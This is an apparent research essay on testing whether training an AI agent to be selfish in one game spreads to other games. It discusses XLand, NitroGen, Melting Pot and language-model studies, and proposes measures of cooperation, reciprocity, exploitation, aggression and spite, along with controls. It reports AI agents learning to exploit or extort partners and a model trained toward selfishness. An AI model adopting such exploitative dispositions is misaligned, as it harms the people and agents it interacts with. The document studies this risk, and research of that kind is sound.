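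Guo and colleagues have so far tested only language models in these games. Models that worked out the rules often scored higher but did not reliably keep cooperating. In the cleaning game, fewer and fewer agents did most of the cleaning, and in the harvest game every team eventually used up the apples. An agent trained to be competent in such games may therefore have no cooperative behavior for later selfish or aggressive training to reduce.

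*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* suggests that sharing one network across different characters may not be enough to give each a consistent style. Its training included an extra objective that rewarded the policy when the persona was recognizable from the play. Without this objective, identification fell to chance in all three substrates. Even with it, little of the style was common to different games. Parts of the system that had learned to match personas to play in Clean Up identified them in Commons Harvest only 1.79 times as often as chance, compared with 3.4 to 4.9 times within a single substrate. These agents also depend on language, because a language model converts written descriptions of the personas into the numbers that guide the policy.

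### Evidence from agents that learned by playing

The experiments with Gathering and Wolfpack offer an early reason to doubt that agents have a single trait of cooperativeness. Leibo and colleagues trained separate networks for the two games and varied several properties of the learner, including network size. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering, by attacking more, but defected less in Wolfpack, by hunting alone less.

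The researchers' explanation is that larger networks were better at learning whichever behavior took more skill, which was attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

In both games, agents also defected more when they gave more weight to future rewards, and defected less when they learned from a larger store of past experience. Attacking in Gathering brings no immediate reward, so an agent has more reason to attack if it gives more weight to the apples it can collect later. A larger store of experience probably helps agents dodge attacks in Gathering and coordinate in Wolfpack. A general property such as patience can therefore make an agent look consistently selfish, even though patience concerns the timing of rewards rather than the treatment of other agents.

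These results are evidence against a single trait in agents that learn each game separately. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that plays both games with one network, because no response learned in Gathering could have carried over to the Wolfpack networks. Leibo and colleagues also limit their claim, treating their learning method as a model of whatever part of cooperation comes from habit rather than conscious deliberation.

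DeepMind's XLand agent is closer to what the test requires. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes training it by reinforcement learning in a vast range of generated 3D games, where other players' goals might conflict with its own. A typical goal is for a black pyramid to be on an orange floor. The agent learned to earn at least some reward in every test game where a human could.

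The researchers then saved 13 versions of the agent from different points in its final round of training and had them play one another in every combination, with 1,000 worlds per pairing. The agent had never trained against any of these versions. In a game modeled on Chicken, each player could collaborate or try to dominate. As training went on, the agent collaborated more with a copy of itself, but it tended to dominate versions from very early in training.

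The researchers suggest that cooperation is harder with a less capable partner. But the agent may also have been exploiting partners that could not defend themselves. Pairing it with a bot that collaborates reliably but never resists exploitation would help separate these explanations.

In another game, the agent had to put one of two spheres on a certain floor, while the other player wanted one of the spheres elsewhere. Both spheres were equally far from the target floor, so the only reason to prefer one was to avoid a conflict. When the agent played with a copy of itself, it increasingly chose the sphere the other player did not want as training went on, although this did not necessarily earn it more reward. An agent with a negative b in the simple model would do the same. The agent had not trained against these partners, so the researchers attribute the change to the range of tasks in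 its training.

This is the best sign that an agent without language pretraining can learn a general way of treating others. The tendency could still be practical, since an object that nobody else is after is usually easier to keep. The experiments followed the agent through its general training but did not test whether rewarding it for dominating in one game changed how much it avoided conflict in another.

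The cooking agent that trained in many kitchens also learned to stay out of its partner's way. In two kitchens it had not trained in, it collided with human partners less often than the other agents did, and people rated it the least frustrating to play with. Jha and colleagues think it had learned a general norm that helps with many partners and layouts. They write that it is unclear whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm unfamiliar people in many situations. Testing whether aggressive training in one game carries over to others would address a small part of that question.

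### Learning what kind of partner one has

An agent may also need a way to judge its partners before it can have anything like reciprocity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on games rather than text. These models base each move on everything that has happened in the game so far.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. In half of the episodes, an agent's partner was another learning agent. In the other half, it was a bot with five fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew these probabilities at random, so the bots varied widely. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer this from the partner's moves.

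Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with one another under two learning algorithms. When the researchers removed the bots or told the agents what partner they faced, the agents ended up defecting against each other. The researchers repeated the experiments with ten random seeds, then examined the process in stages.

An agent that trained only against the bots learned to identify its partner's strategy during an episode and switch to the best reply. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of the first learned extortion, which means cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping the larger share of the gains.

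A player could practice extortion with the following rule, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from earlier:

| Previous round | Chance that the extorting player cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extorting player cooperated | 30% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

A partner who always cooperates with the extorting player averages about 2.1 points per round, while the extorting player averages about 3.3. A partner who always defects soon ends up in mutual defection, where each player gets 1 point per round. The partner therefore does better by cooperating, even though the split is unfair.

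Two players who both followed this fixed rule would eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. The learning agents avoided this because they also adapted to each other. When Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had learned extortion, each pressured the other into cooperating more within an episode. Further training reinforced this change, and both moved toward full cooperation.

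None of this requires an agent to value its partner's reward. In one of the two algorithms, a model predicts how the game will continue, and the agent uses the predictions to choose its moves:

**chance of a move ∝ predicted chance of that move × exp(β × expected future reward)**

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly the agent favors moves with a higher expected reward. If the model predicts that the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but the expected reward for defecting is higher by 1/β, the agent defects 73% of the time. The first factor is like a habit, since the model learns it from past play. The second includes only the agent's own reward, but it depends on the model's prediction of how the partner will respond.

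Selfish training could change either factor. The agent might become more used to defecting, or come to expect different behavior from its partners. The latter would change its beliefs, not how much it values its partners' welfare. Training against a single predictable opponent could also weaken the agent's ability to tell partners apart, since it would no longer need to. In these experiments, cooperation depended on agents having to work out who they were playing with, so losing that ability might be enough to make them defect.

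The experiments cover only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so they don't show whether an agent would judge a partner the same way in Clean Up or Coins. They do suggest including varied, unlabeled partners in the training mix, because otherwise self-interested agents may already be defecting when the narrow training begins.

### Foundation models that learn from gameplay

Another possible starting agent is a game-playing foundation model, which developers train on many games at once and can then adapt to new ones. Many of these models learn by imitating recorded players. Reinforcement learning needs a reward from each game, such as the score, and *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes that this typically limits it to one game at a time.

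NitroGen is the closest to a model without language. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) based it on a robotics model but removed the part that processes language. They trained it on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The videos show the player's controller on screen, so another program could work out which buttons the player was pressing. NitroGen takes a single frame of the game as input and produces the next 16 controller actions.

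The NitroGen paper tests its model on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, including boss fights, navigation and puzzles, but no social dilemmas. In a separate experiment, one game was left out of the initial training and the model was then fine-tuned on it. In a 3D action game with little training data, the model's success rate on combat tasks was 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of the same network trained from scratch. The advantage was 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks specific to that game.

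Fighting skill therefore seems to carry over between games fairly well. A NitroGen model trained to attack in one game might win more fights in others without being more inclined to start them. Magne and colleagues measured how well the fine-tuned model played its new game, but did not report how its behavior changed in the games it had already been trained on.

A more basic problem with testing NitroGen for spillover is that it reacts to one frame at a time, so it cannot remember that a partner cooperated a minute ago unless the screen still shows it. It could become more aggressive but could not show much reciprocity. It would need memory and training in social games first.

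NitroGen's training also included some language. Its image encoder, SigLIP 2, was trained on images together with text, and the videos sometimes include livestream chats. More importantly, NitroGen imitates people, so it may have picked up human patterns of aggression or restraint without any text about them.

*Game-TARS* (2025) reports good results in unfamiliar browser games, shooters and navigation tasks. But its training included multimodal reasoning data as well as gameplay, so it would be a poor choice for testing what an agent can learn without language. None of these foundation models appears to have been tested in a social dilemma in published work. The XLand experiments remain the nearest evidence on an agent that learned many games without text.

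### What a positive or null result would show

If selfish training in one game made an agent without language pretraining more selfish in several quite different games, beyond any change in the control arm, this would show that spillover does not require language pretraining. Language models could still change for a different reason. Training might strengthen a selfish character that a language model learned from text, while it might change how the game agent responds to contested items.

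A positive result in a model like NitroGen would be harder to interpret than one in an agent like XLand's. It would show that a model can acquire a general disposition without being trained to produce language, but the model might have learned that disposition from human players. An agent that learned only by trial and error could not have learned it from them.

A null result would be more ambiguous. The agent might lack a disposition because it had read nothing about selfishness, or because its games had given it no reason to develop common features. Comparing it with an existing language model would not settle the matter, since the two would also differ in size, memory and experience of games. A better comparison would use two copies of the same untrained network. One would learn from text before it learned the games, and the other would learn only the games. Both would have to become equally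 competent before the same narrow training, and each would need its own control arm. Then:

**effect of text = spillover in the agent with text − spillover in the agent without text**

| Spillover without text | Spillover with text | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Similar | Learning many games is enough, and text adds little |
| Clear | Larger | Games can create a disposition, and text makes it stronger or broader |
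| None | Clear | Text supplies something that this mix of games did not |
| None | None | Text made no detectable difference, but the training or the measures may have been too weak |

The third outcome would not show that text about selfish people was responsible, because any text might have helped the network learn more general features. Adding a copy pretrained only on technical text would help separate these possibilities. The outcome would also apply only to the games used, since a wider mix of games might have produced a disposition to shift without any text.

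To find out why an agent showed no spillover, researchers could search its network for a signal that marks contested items in several games. They could then artificially increase that signal, as Zhang and colleagues did with altruism in a language model. If the agent began grabbing contested items in all the games, it would have a shared mechanism that the narrow training had not changed. If they found no such signal, or if changing it affected only one game, the agent may have had no general disposition to shift.

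## How to score cooperation, reciprocity and aggression across different games

A spillover test needs scores for how an agent treats others, whether the agent learned from text or only from play. The agent's own return is a poor measure of this because it can rise when the agent treats others worse. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner who always cooperates. If the agent switches from cooperating to defecting, its return rises from 3 to 4 points per round while its partner's falls from 3 to 0. The focal return, Melting Pot's main score, rises by a third even though the pair's total falls from 6 points to 4.

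Two agents can also earn the same return in different ways. With a cooperative partner, an agent that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both get 3 points per round, and they differ only when the partner defects. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies of language models for relying on average scores and win rates, which hide such differences. *Beyond the high score* (2025) profiles the cooperative abilities of agents entered in Melting Pot's 2023 contest by combining their scores with the demands of each scenario.

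Adding up all the players' returns does not work for every game either. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total is always zero in games where one player's gain is another's loss.

### Five measures

A tester can instead count the agent's actions. Each measure in the table needs a game and partners that leave few explanations for those actions other than the tendency being measured.

| Measure | Game and partners | Events to log |
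|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | Clean Up with three bots that never clean | Cleaning that removes pollution; steps the agent is active |
| Reciprocity | Coins with a partner that takes only its own color in some episodes and every coin in others | Color of each coin and who took it |
| Exploitation | Coins with a partner that takes only its own color | Partner's coins that the agent took or passed up |
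| Aggression | Territory: Rooms with motionless bots (unprovoked); Commons Harvest: Open with bots that fire readily (provoked) | Each shot, its target, and any recent harm by that target |
| Spite | Externality Mushrooms with bots that eat mostly red mushrooms | Orange mushrooms eaten; red mushrooms destroyed |

The cooperation rate is the simplest:

**cooperation rate = cooperative choices / all choices in which the agent could have cooperated**

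In Clean Up, a tester can score cooperation by the share of the agent's active time spent cleaning. The bots should never clean, because if they already do all the cleaning, an agent that leaves it to them is not being selfish. For Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues count the wolves near the prey at each capture. The average ranges from 1, if the wolves always hunted alone, to 2, if they always hunted together.

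Reciprocity is the difference between two probabilities:

**reciprocity = P(cooperate | partner cooperated) − P(cooperate | partner defected)**

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) calculated this for 25 language models, pooling each model's choices across several cooperation games and opponents. Four of the models show how widely the results vary.

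| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Reciprocity, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

GPT-5 Nano's reciprocity score is close to zero because it almost never cooperates, but an agent that always cooperates would also score zero. A fall in reciprocity after selfish training is therefore hard to interpret without the cooperation rate.

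An agent can also look reciprocal without paying any attention to its partner. If it tends to repeat its own last move and its partner plays tit-for-tat, the partner's moves will match its own. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only rounds that follow the agent's own cooperation:

**drop after betrayal = P(cooperate | both cooperated) − P(cooperate | only the agent cooperated)**

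In Coins, an agent earns the most points by taking coins of either color, whether its partner takes only its own coins or takes every coin. If the agent leaves more of the cooperative partner's coins alone, maximizing its own points does not explain the difference.

Exploitation measures what an agent does to a partner who always cooperates:

**exploitation = harmful gains taken / harmful gains available**

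In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one measure is the share of rounds in which the agent defects against a partner that never retaliates. In Coins, the matching measure is the share of the partner's coins within reach that the agent takes. With this partner, fear of retaliation cannot explain any restraint.

The last round of a game offers a similar test if the agent knows it is the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first of ten rounds and more than 54% of the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% typically for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game.

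The formula for aggression corrects for time when no attack was possible:

**aggression = 1,000 × harmful acts / steps in which the agent and a possible target are both active**

Aggression should be measured per step that a rival is present. Suppose an agent removes its only rival for 600 steps of a 1,000-step episode and fires at it eight times in the other 400. Dividing by the whole episode gives 8 shots per 1,000 steps, and the agent looks more peaceful the longer its rival is gone. Dividing by the 400 steps gives 20 per 1,000. As in Gathering, the tester should count shots instead of hits, so that an agent with poor aim doesn't score as less aggressive.

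An attack counts as provoked if the target has recently done harm, say within the last 50 steps, and as unprovoked otherwise. The rate of provoked attacks also depends on how often the other players attack, so a tester can compare it only between agents that faced the same bots.

Spite is the return an agent gives up in order to lower another player's:

**spite = own return if it had left the others alone − own return after harming them**

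Harm counts as aggression only when the agent gives up points to cause it, since an agent that profits from harm may just be greedy. In most games, a tester would have to estimate what the agent could have earned otherwise. The orange mushrooms make this easier because the penalty for eating one is fixed, so an agent that eats 30 gives up at least 3 points. An agent that steers carelessly may eat some by accident, so the tester should also count how many it eats when it is alone.

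Boat Race, another Melting Pot substrate, gives a less clear signal. Two players row a boat, and each can either paddle or flail. Flailing beside a partner who paddles lowers the partner's reward by 0.5 points at a time and usually lowers the agent's own reward too. But an agent that has never learned to row in time with others would also flail.

### Why the partners should follow a script

When the tested agents play one another, each agent's behavior affects how the others behave. Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time after its partner cooperates and 10% of the time after its partner defects. In a long game between two copies, each cooperates in half of the rounds. If training lowers the 90% to 80%, two trained copies cooperate in only a third of the rounds, because each defection makes another more likely. An untrained copy playing a trained one cooperates in 41% of rounds instead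 of 50%, although its own policy hasn't changed.

Scripted partners remove this feedback. With a bot that always cooperates, the trained agent's cooperation falls from 90% to 80%, exactly the change in its policy. Its cooperation stays at 10% with a bot that always defects, so the agent has become less cooperative only toward cooperative partners.

Affonso used 13 fixed strategies as opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Jung and colleagues used four, two generous and two extortionate, and had every model play 50 games of 30 rounds against each one. They subtracted the model's cooperation rate with the extortionate strategies from its rate with the generous ones. A model that cooperates equally with both kinds scores zero, and it is easy to exploit if it cooperates often.

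To measure reciprocity, the best partner is one whose moves the tester has drawn at random before the game. These moves can't be a response to the agent's, so if the agent cooperates more after the partner cooperates, the partner's move is the likely cause. A tit-for-tat bot also follows a script, but its moves depend on what the agent did.

### When an attack enforces a rule

Even with scripted partners, the same act can have different meanings. In two scenarios of Commons Harvest: Open, a pair of visiting bots strip the apple patches bare, firing readily in one scenario and never in the other. In both, Agapiou and colleagues recommend that the residents shoot at the visitors when they come too close to a patch. Shooting at a bot that never fires may therefore protect everyone's food. In Allelopathic Harvest, where a player hit twice within 50 steps loses 10 points, the designers say players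 can use the beam to punish others or to compete for berries.

A tester should therefore log whether the target had attacked the agent, harmed the group or done neither. The tester still can't infer the agent's motive from this log alone. In Clean Up, even a purely selfish agent has good reason to shoot free-riders instead of cleaners, because removing a free-rider leaves it more apples, while removing a cleaner means fewer apples later.

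Third-party punishment games separate these motives better. The agent sees one player cheat another and can pay to fine the cheat, but gains nothing by doing so. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes such a game. It would also help to let the agent fine players who have behaved well. If it pays to fine 60% of cheats and 5% of honest players, it is probably enforcing a norm. If it fines 60% of cheats and 55% of honest players, its motive seems to be harming players regardless of what they have done.

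An agent that punishes others to enforce a norm is not necessarily cooperative. In a one-shot Public Goods Game, free-riders punished others just as much as cooperators did, according to *Punishment*, a review of research on people and other animals.

Spiteful behavior can also be a form of punishment. Some of the bots in Coins respond to a third mismatched coin by going after their partner's coins for 75 steps, even at their own expense, and then ignore color for another 75 steps. *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* describes how people in experiments can often pay a small fee to impose a larger fine on another player. An agent that eats orange mushrooms among greedy bots may be punishing them, but that motive is unlikely if it starts before the bots have eaten anything.

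### A common scale

The measures have different units, and even the same measure can have a different normal range in each game. Spending 30% of one's time cleaning may be generous in one scenario and ordinary in another. A tester can put the scores on a common scale by running two reference policies in each game, one cooperative and one defecting, with the same partners that the agent meets. If x is the agent's raw score, then:

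**common score = (x − defecting reference) / (cooperative reference − defecting reference)**

The defecting policy scores 0 and the cooperative one scores 1. Take an invented case in Clean Up, where the defecting policy cleans for 10% of the time and the cooperative one for 50%. An agent that cleans for 30% of the time before narrow training and 18% afterwards falls from 0.5 to 0.2:

**before: (30 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.5**

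**after: (18 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.2**

If the control arm ends at 26%, or 0.4, the spillover is −0.2.

The formula also works when a lower raw score is more cooperative. Suppose the references in Coins take 0% and 80% of the partner's coins within reach, and the agent goes from 20% to 36%. Its common score falls from 0.75 to 0.55. This change is smaller than the one in Clean Up, even though the raw change is larger (16 percentage points versus 12).

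The references have to suit the scenario. Apples in Clean Up grow best when two players clean at once. If four focal agents share the cleaning while three bots free-ride, each agent cleans half the time, so 50% is a reasonable cooperative reference. If all seven players share it, each needs to clean only 29% of the time, so an agent that cleans 30% of the time is already doing its part.

Leibo and colleagues trained their cooperative reference policies for Gathering in games where apples were plentiful and players returned soon after being shot. They trained the defecting policies in games where apples were scarce and players stayed out longer. In Melting Pot, a tester could use prosocial training for the cooperative reference policy and write a script for the defecting one.

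The scale becomes unreliable when the two references are close together. An error of 2 percentage points in the raw score shifts the common score by 0.05 when the references are 40 points apart, but by 0.5 when they are 4 points apart. In the second case, the tester should probably drop the game. Melting Pot's scale for returns has this weakness in some scenarios. In Clean Up with three free-riding bots, an agent trained directly on the scenario did no better than random play, so the two intended references were about the same.

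Simple policies have an advantage over human averages as references for language models, because a tester can run them in the same game. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) did this in a repeated Public Goods Game, where people usually contribute less as the game goes on. Only one of the 11 language models with complete results did so. A scripted player that contributes more when others do cut its contribution from 48% of its money to 7%, much as people do. The game can therefore produce the human pattern, so its design is probably not why the other models failed to show it.

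*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how much language models cooperated, even though it does not change which strategy is best. The size of the effect depended on the model and the language of the prompt. The common scale does not correct for this if its references are scripts that ignore payoff size. The tester should at least keep the payoffs the same before and after training and, if possible, repeat the test with larger ones.

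### Whether the measures reflect one trait

Averaging the scores into a single score for selfishness makes sense only if they share a scale and tend to rise and fall together.

People are somewhat consistent in how much they cooperate across games. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, studied more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that those who cooperated more in one economic game tended to cooperate more in others.

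Punishment seems to be a separate trait from cooperation. *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* applied factor analysis to 12 measures from economic games, looking for a few underlying variables that could explain why some scores go together. One factor covered giving, trust, contributions to public goods and restraint with shared resources. The other covered fining people and rejecting their offers. Each of these measures was related to one factor and almost unrelated to the other. *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* found the same two traits in a large set of games played for real money. These results are a good reason to keep provoked aggression out of a cooperation score.

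Even in people, much of the behavior is specific to the game. In the factor analysis, the two factors together explained only 26% of the variation in how much investors sent in the Trust Game.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. In Affonso's 38 games, models that cooperated more also tended to be more trusting, but they did not demand less when bargaining. In a statistical summary of the models' behavior, the two largest components explained about 35% of the variation. That figure is a poor estimate of how much a common social trait explains, because the analysis also included features such as how consistent a model's choices were.

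Some of these correlations may also look weaker than they are. Affonso tested nine of the 25 models only once against each opponent in each game, and noisy scores reduce correlations:

**observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)**

A score's reliability is how well it correlates with itself when the tester repeats the measurement. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between them will look like 0.3. Models from one developer also often resemble one another, so 25 models from seven developers provide fewer than 25 independent comparisons.

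*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) tested 41 models in six games and found no uniform tendency to favor others. In a game where the group's result depends on whoever makes the least effort, 64% of the models came close to the best outcome for everyone. In a shared-resource game, fewer than 1% did. A common trait could still affect behavior in both games, because the models that cooperate most in one might also cooperate most in the other, even if all of them find the shared resource harder to manage. Checking this would require comparing the models' rankings across games, not their average scores.

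*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) found that prompting a model with a higher level of altruism made it give or invest more in the Dictator Game, both roles of the Trust Game and the Public Goods Game. This held for all five models tested. The prompt had little effect in the Bomb Game, which measures risk-taking. A single change can therefore shift several social measures together. But a prompt about altruism applies to every game, so the result may not carry over to training that rewards defection in only one game.

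None of these studies measures whether one agent's scores in different games change together after narrow training, as a spillover test must. Scores in two games could be uncorrelated across models even if selfish training would lower both, because models may differ for many other reasons, including what their developers taught them about particular games.

Weak correlations do mean that a tester needs many games. If the average correlation between two games is r, the average score over k games has a reliability of:

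**k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

If scores in different games correlate at r = 0.1, about what Jagadeesh and colleagues found between alignment tests, the score in one game barely predicts the score in another. An average over eight games then has a reliability of 0.47, which is also how strongly it should correlate with the average over eight other games of the same kind. If r = 0.3, the reliability is 0.77.

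They also make a single total misleading. If an agent's common score for cooperation falls by 0.3 while its score for peacefulness rises by 0.3, the average does not change, even though the agent treats others quite differently. A tester should report each measure separately for each game. A rise in exploitation alone could still reveal a disposition if it appeared in Coins, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Dictator Game. The agent would have become more willing to profit from those who don't retaliate, without becoming more violent or spiteful.

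## Other explanations of a shift and the controls that rule them out

An agent may cooperate less after selfish training for reasons other than increased selfishness. Suppose it now spends 18% of its time cleaning the river in Clean Up, down from 30%. It may have forgotten how to clean, developed a habit of pressing another button, or come to expect that nobody else will help. A tester can distinguish these possibilities by adding games, partners and control arms in which each would lead to different behavior.

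### Lost skill

Narrow training changes network parameters that the agent also uses in other games, so it can damage unrelated skills. To clean the river, an agent has to walk to the water, face the pollution and fire the right beam. If it can no longer do any one of these, it may go back to the orchard and eat apples that grow because other players clean the river, just as a free-rider would.

One check is to let the agent play Clean Up alone, where even a purely selfish agent must clean to keep the apples growing. If the agent cleans much less than the control arm here too, it has probably lost some of its skill at cleaning. If it cleans well alone but leaves the work to others in a group, lost skill is a poor explanation for the shift.

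Playing alone doesn't test skills that involve other players, such as keeping out of their way. The tester can check these skills with a version of the game in which every player receives the group's average reward. A selfish agent then gains from whatever helps the group, so poor teamwork suggests a loss of skill.

The agent can respond to a shared reward only if its input shows that the reward is shared. A language model can get this information from the prompt, but an agent that sees only the map would have to learn to recognize the shared-reward version, perhaps by a colored border, before the narrow training. Collaborative Cooking doesn't have this problem because its players already need one another's work.

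### General effects of further training

Further training can end cooperation even when the game and its rewards stay the same. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) started with agents that had learned to cooperate in a small two-player version of Clean Up by imitating a scripted teacher. These agents passed a test of cooperation in 99.4% of 512 evaluations. The researchers then gave copies of them 200 rounds of reinforcement learning.

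The result depended on the optimizer, the method that turns errors into changes in a network's parameters. All 60 runs that kept the original rewards lost cooperation with Adam, a common optimizer, but none of the 60 did with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler one.

Hao and colleagues counted cooperation as lost when a pair failed five checks in a row. Each check required enough reward, enough apples and low enough pollution. Clumsy agents could fail these checks as easily as selfish ones, so the result doesn't show that the agents became selfish.

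To account for such losses, the control arm should train in the same game as the selfish arm, with the same optimizer and number of steps, but with a reward that favors cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the tester could reward the selfish arm with its own points and the control arm with the pair's total. With the earlier payoffs, cooperating adds 2 points to the control arm's reward whatever its partner does.

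The two arms should also change their policies by similar amounts. A common measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p₀(a) is the probability of action a before training and p₁(a) the probability afterwards, then in any one situation:

**KL = sum over all actions of p₀(a) × ln(p₀(a) / p₁(a))**

The tester averages the KL divergence over many situations in the training game. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL divergence on the new task reliably predicted how much models forgot, whether they were trained by reinforcement learning or on examples. Later evidence is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was often negative for one of two datasets, though each correlation came from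 only six results. Matching the arms on KL divergence makes the comparison fairer, but the tester still has to check directly for lost skill.

Matching how much the selfish and control arms change is difficult if the starting agent already cooperates most of the time. If it cooperates in 80% of rounds, selfish training that lowers this to 10% gives a KL divergence of 1.36, while cooperative training that raises it to 95% gives only 0.14. Starting at 50% would solve the problem, since a fall to 10% and a rise to 90% both give 0.51. Otherwise, the tester could save copies of the selfish arm throughout training and include an early one that has changed about as much as the control arm.

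Another limitation of the cooperative arm is that its reward may itself raise cooperation in the held-out games. Suppose the selfish arm ends with a common score of 0.30 and the cooperative arm with 0.60. The selfish reward, the cooperative reward or both could have caused the 0.30 gap. A second control arm, trained on a game with no other players, helps separate the two effects. If it ends at 0.45, selfish training accounts for about half the gap.

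Agents in this second arm might collect fruit alone, using the same actions as in the social games. A language model could solve one-player puzzles in the same prompt format. But agents in this arm get no practice with a partner, so it can't replace the cooperative arm, which changes only the training game's reward.

### Copied actions

Suppose an agent fires its beam in 5% of steps, and selfish training slightly increases the network's preference for the fire button in every situation. If this multiplies the odds of firing by e, about 2.7, the agent will fire in 12.5% of steps. It may look much more aggressive in every game with a beam, even if its firing doesn't depend on whether anyone is in the way.

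An agent may seem more aggressive in Clean Up only because it is repeating a button press it learned in the training game. To test this, the tester should vary which button does what between training runs. In half of the runs, the button for defecting in the training game could also fire the beam in Clean Up. In the other half, it could do something harmless there, such as turning left. The buttons should be assigned before the agent learns the games, because remapping them just before the test would confuse an agent that had never used the new layout. If aggression rises only in the first half, the agent is probably repeating the button press. If it rises equally in both, the button doesn't explain the change.

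If the agent is a language model, the tester can rename the moves and also reverse their order in half of the prompts, because the selfish model that Tennant and colleagues trained seemed to rely on the moves' names in some prompts and on their order in others.

Using both orders also makes it possible to estimate how much of a change is due to position. Suppose cooperation falls by 20 percentage points in the trained order and rises by 10 in the reversed order:

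**change common to both orders = (−20 + 10) / 2 = −5**

**change that depends on order = (−20 − 10) / 2 = −15**

Only the first number could reflect greater selfishness. A test that used only the order used in training would have overstated any increase in selfishness by a factor of four.

### Changed expectations

An agent may defect because it has become more pessimistic about its partners. In the Stag Hunt from earlier, stag is the better choice only if the partner is more likely than not to choose it too.

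Suppose the agent thinks its partner will choose stag with probability 0.7, so its expected payoff is 2.8 points from stag and 2.4 from hare. If training lowers that estimate to 0.4, the expected payoffs become 1.6 and 1.8, and the agent switches to hare without caring any less about its partner.

Training can cause such pessimism if the partner plays tit-for-tat. When an agent learns to defect, its partner defects almost every time, while the partner in the cooperative control arm cooperates. The two arms then differ in their partners' behavior as well as their rewards. To prevent this, the tester can choose the partner's moves at random before training and use the same sequence in both arms.

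In the held-out games, the agent can move second. If the partner has already cooperated in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can't be self-defense. Moving second in Stag Hunt likewise rules out distrust as a reason for choosing hare.

Most Melting Pot games have no fixed order of moves, so the agent has to judge its partner from what it sees, as in the experiments by Weis and colleagues. The tester can pair the agent with a bot that always cooperates and watch how the agent's behavior changes during the episode. A merely pessimistic agent should become more cooperative as evidence builds that the bot can be trusted. A selfish agent may exploit the bot more once it learns that the bot never retaliates.

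A tester can also ask a language model to predict its partner's next move. It is better to do this in a separate copy of the game, because making a prediction could affect the model's own choice.

### Better calculation of payoffs

An agent trained to earn more points may simply get better at working out which move earns the most. If it used to cooperate because it misread the payoff table, more accurate calculation would make it look more selfish.

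In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on economics problems. The model was trained first on 868 worked solutions, then on 1,800 problems with a reward for correct, properly formatted answers. The problems covered topics such as behavioral biases, repeated games and equilibria, but the model did not play against anyone during training.

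The researchers then had the model play ten games against itself, 20 times each. They counted how often the result was a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own move. The average rate rose from 59% before training to 69% after. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, so a move toward equilibrium there looks the same as growing selfishness.

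The results for individual games are less clear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model reached equilibrium in 19 of 20 games before training and in all 20 after. In Stag Hunt, the number rose from 10 to 12, but the score doesn't show whether the players coordinated on stag or on hare, since both are equilibria. Much of the gain in games with simultaneous moves came from one game, Wait-Go, where the rate rose from 25% to 65%. The comparison didn't include a copy of the model trained on unrelated problems, so some of the improvement could have come from further practice in reasoning.

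To detect better calculation, a tester should include games in which the selfish and cooperative choices are the same. Suppose one move is best for both players, but the agent has to do some arithmetic to see this. If the agent chooses it 70% of the time before training and 95% afterwards, better calculation can explain the improvement, but greater selfishness can't, because the move was already in the agent's own interest.

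The tester can also ask a language model to earn as many points as possible for its partner. A model that has only become better at calculating should do this better than before. In the Dictator Game, it takes almost no calculation to see that keeping everything earns the most, so a fall in giving is more likely to reflect a change in how the model treats others than better calculation.

Training a model to calculate may also make it more selfish. Economics problems often assume that each player cares only about its own payoff, and the model may learn to approach every interaction that way. An additional control arm trained on economics problems would show how much of the shift can occur without any reward for defecting against a partner.

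### Reward scale

Although multiplying every reward in a game by the same positive number leaves the best strategies unchanged, it can change what an agent learns.

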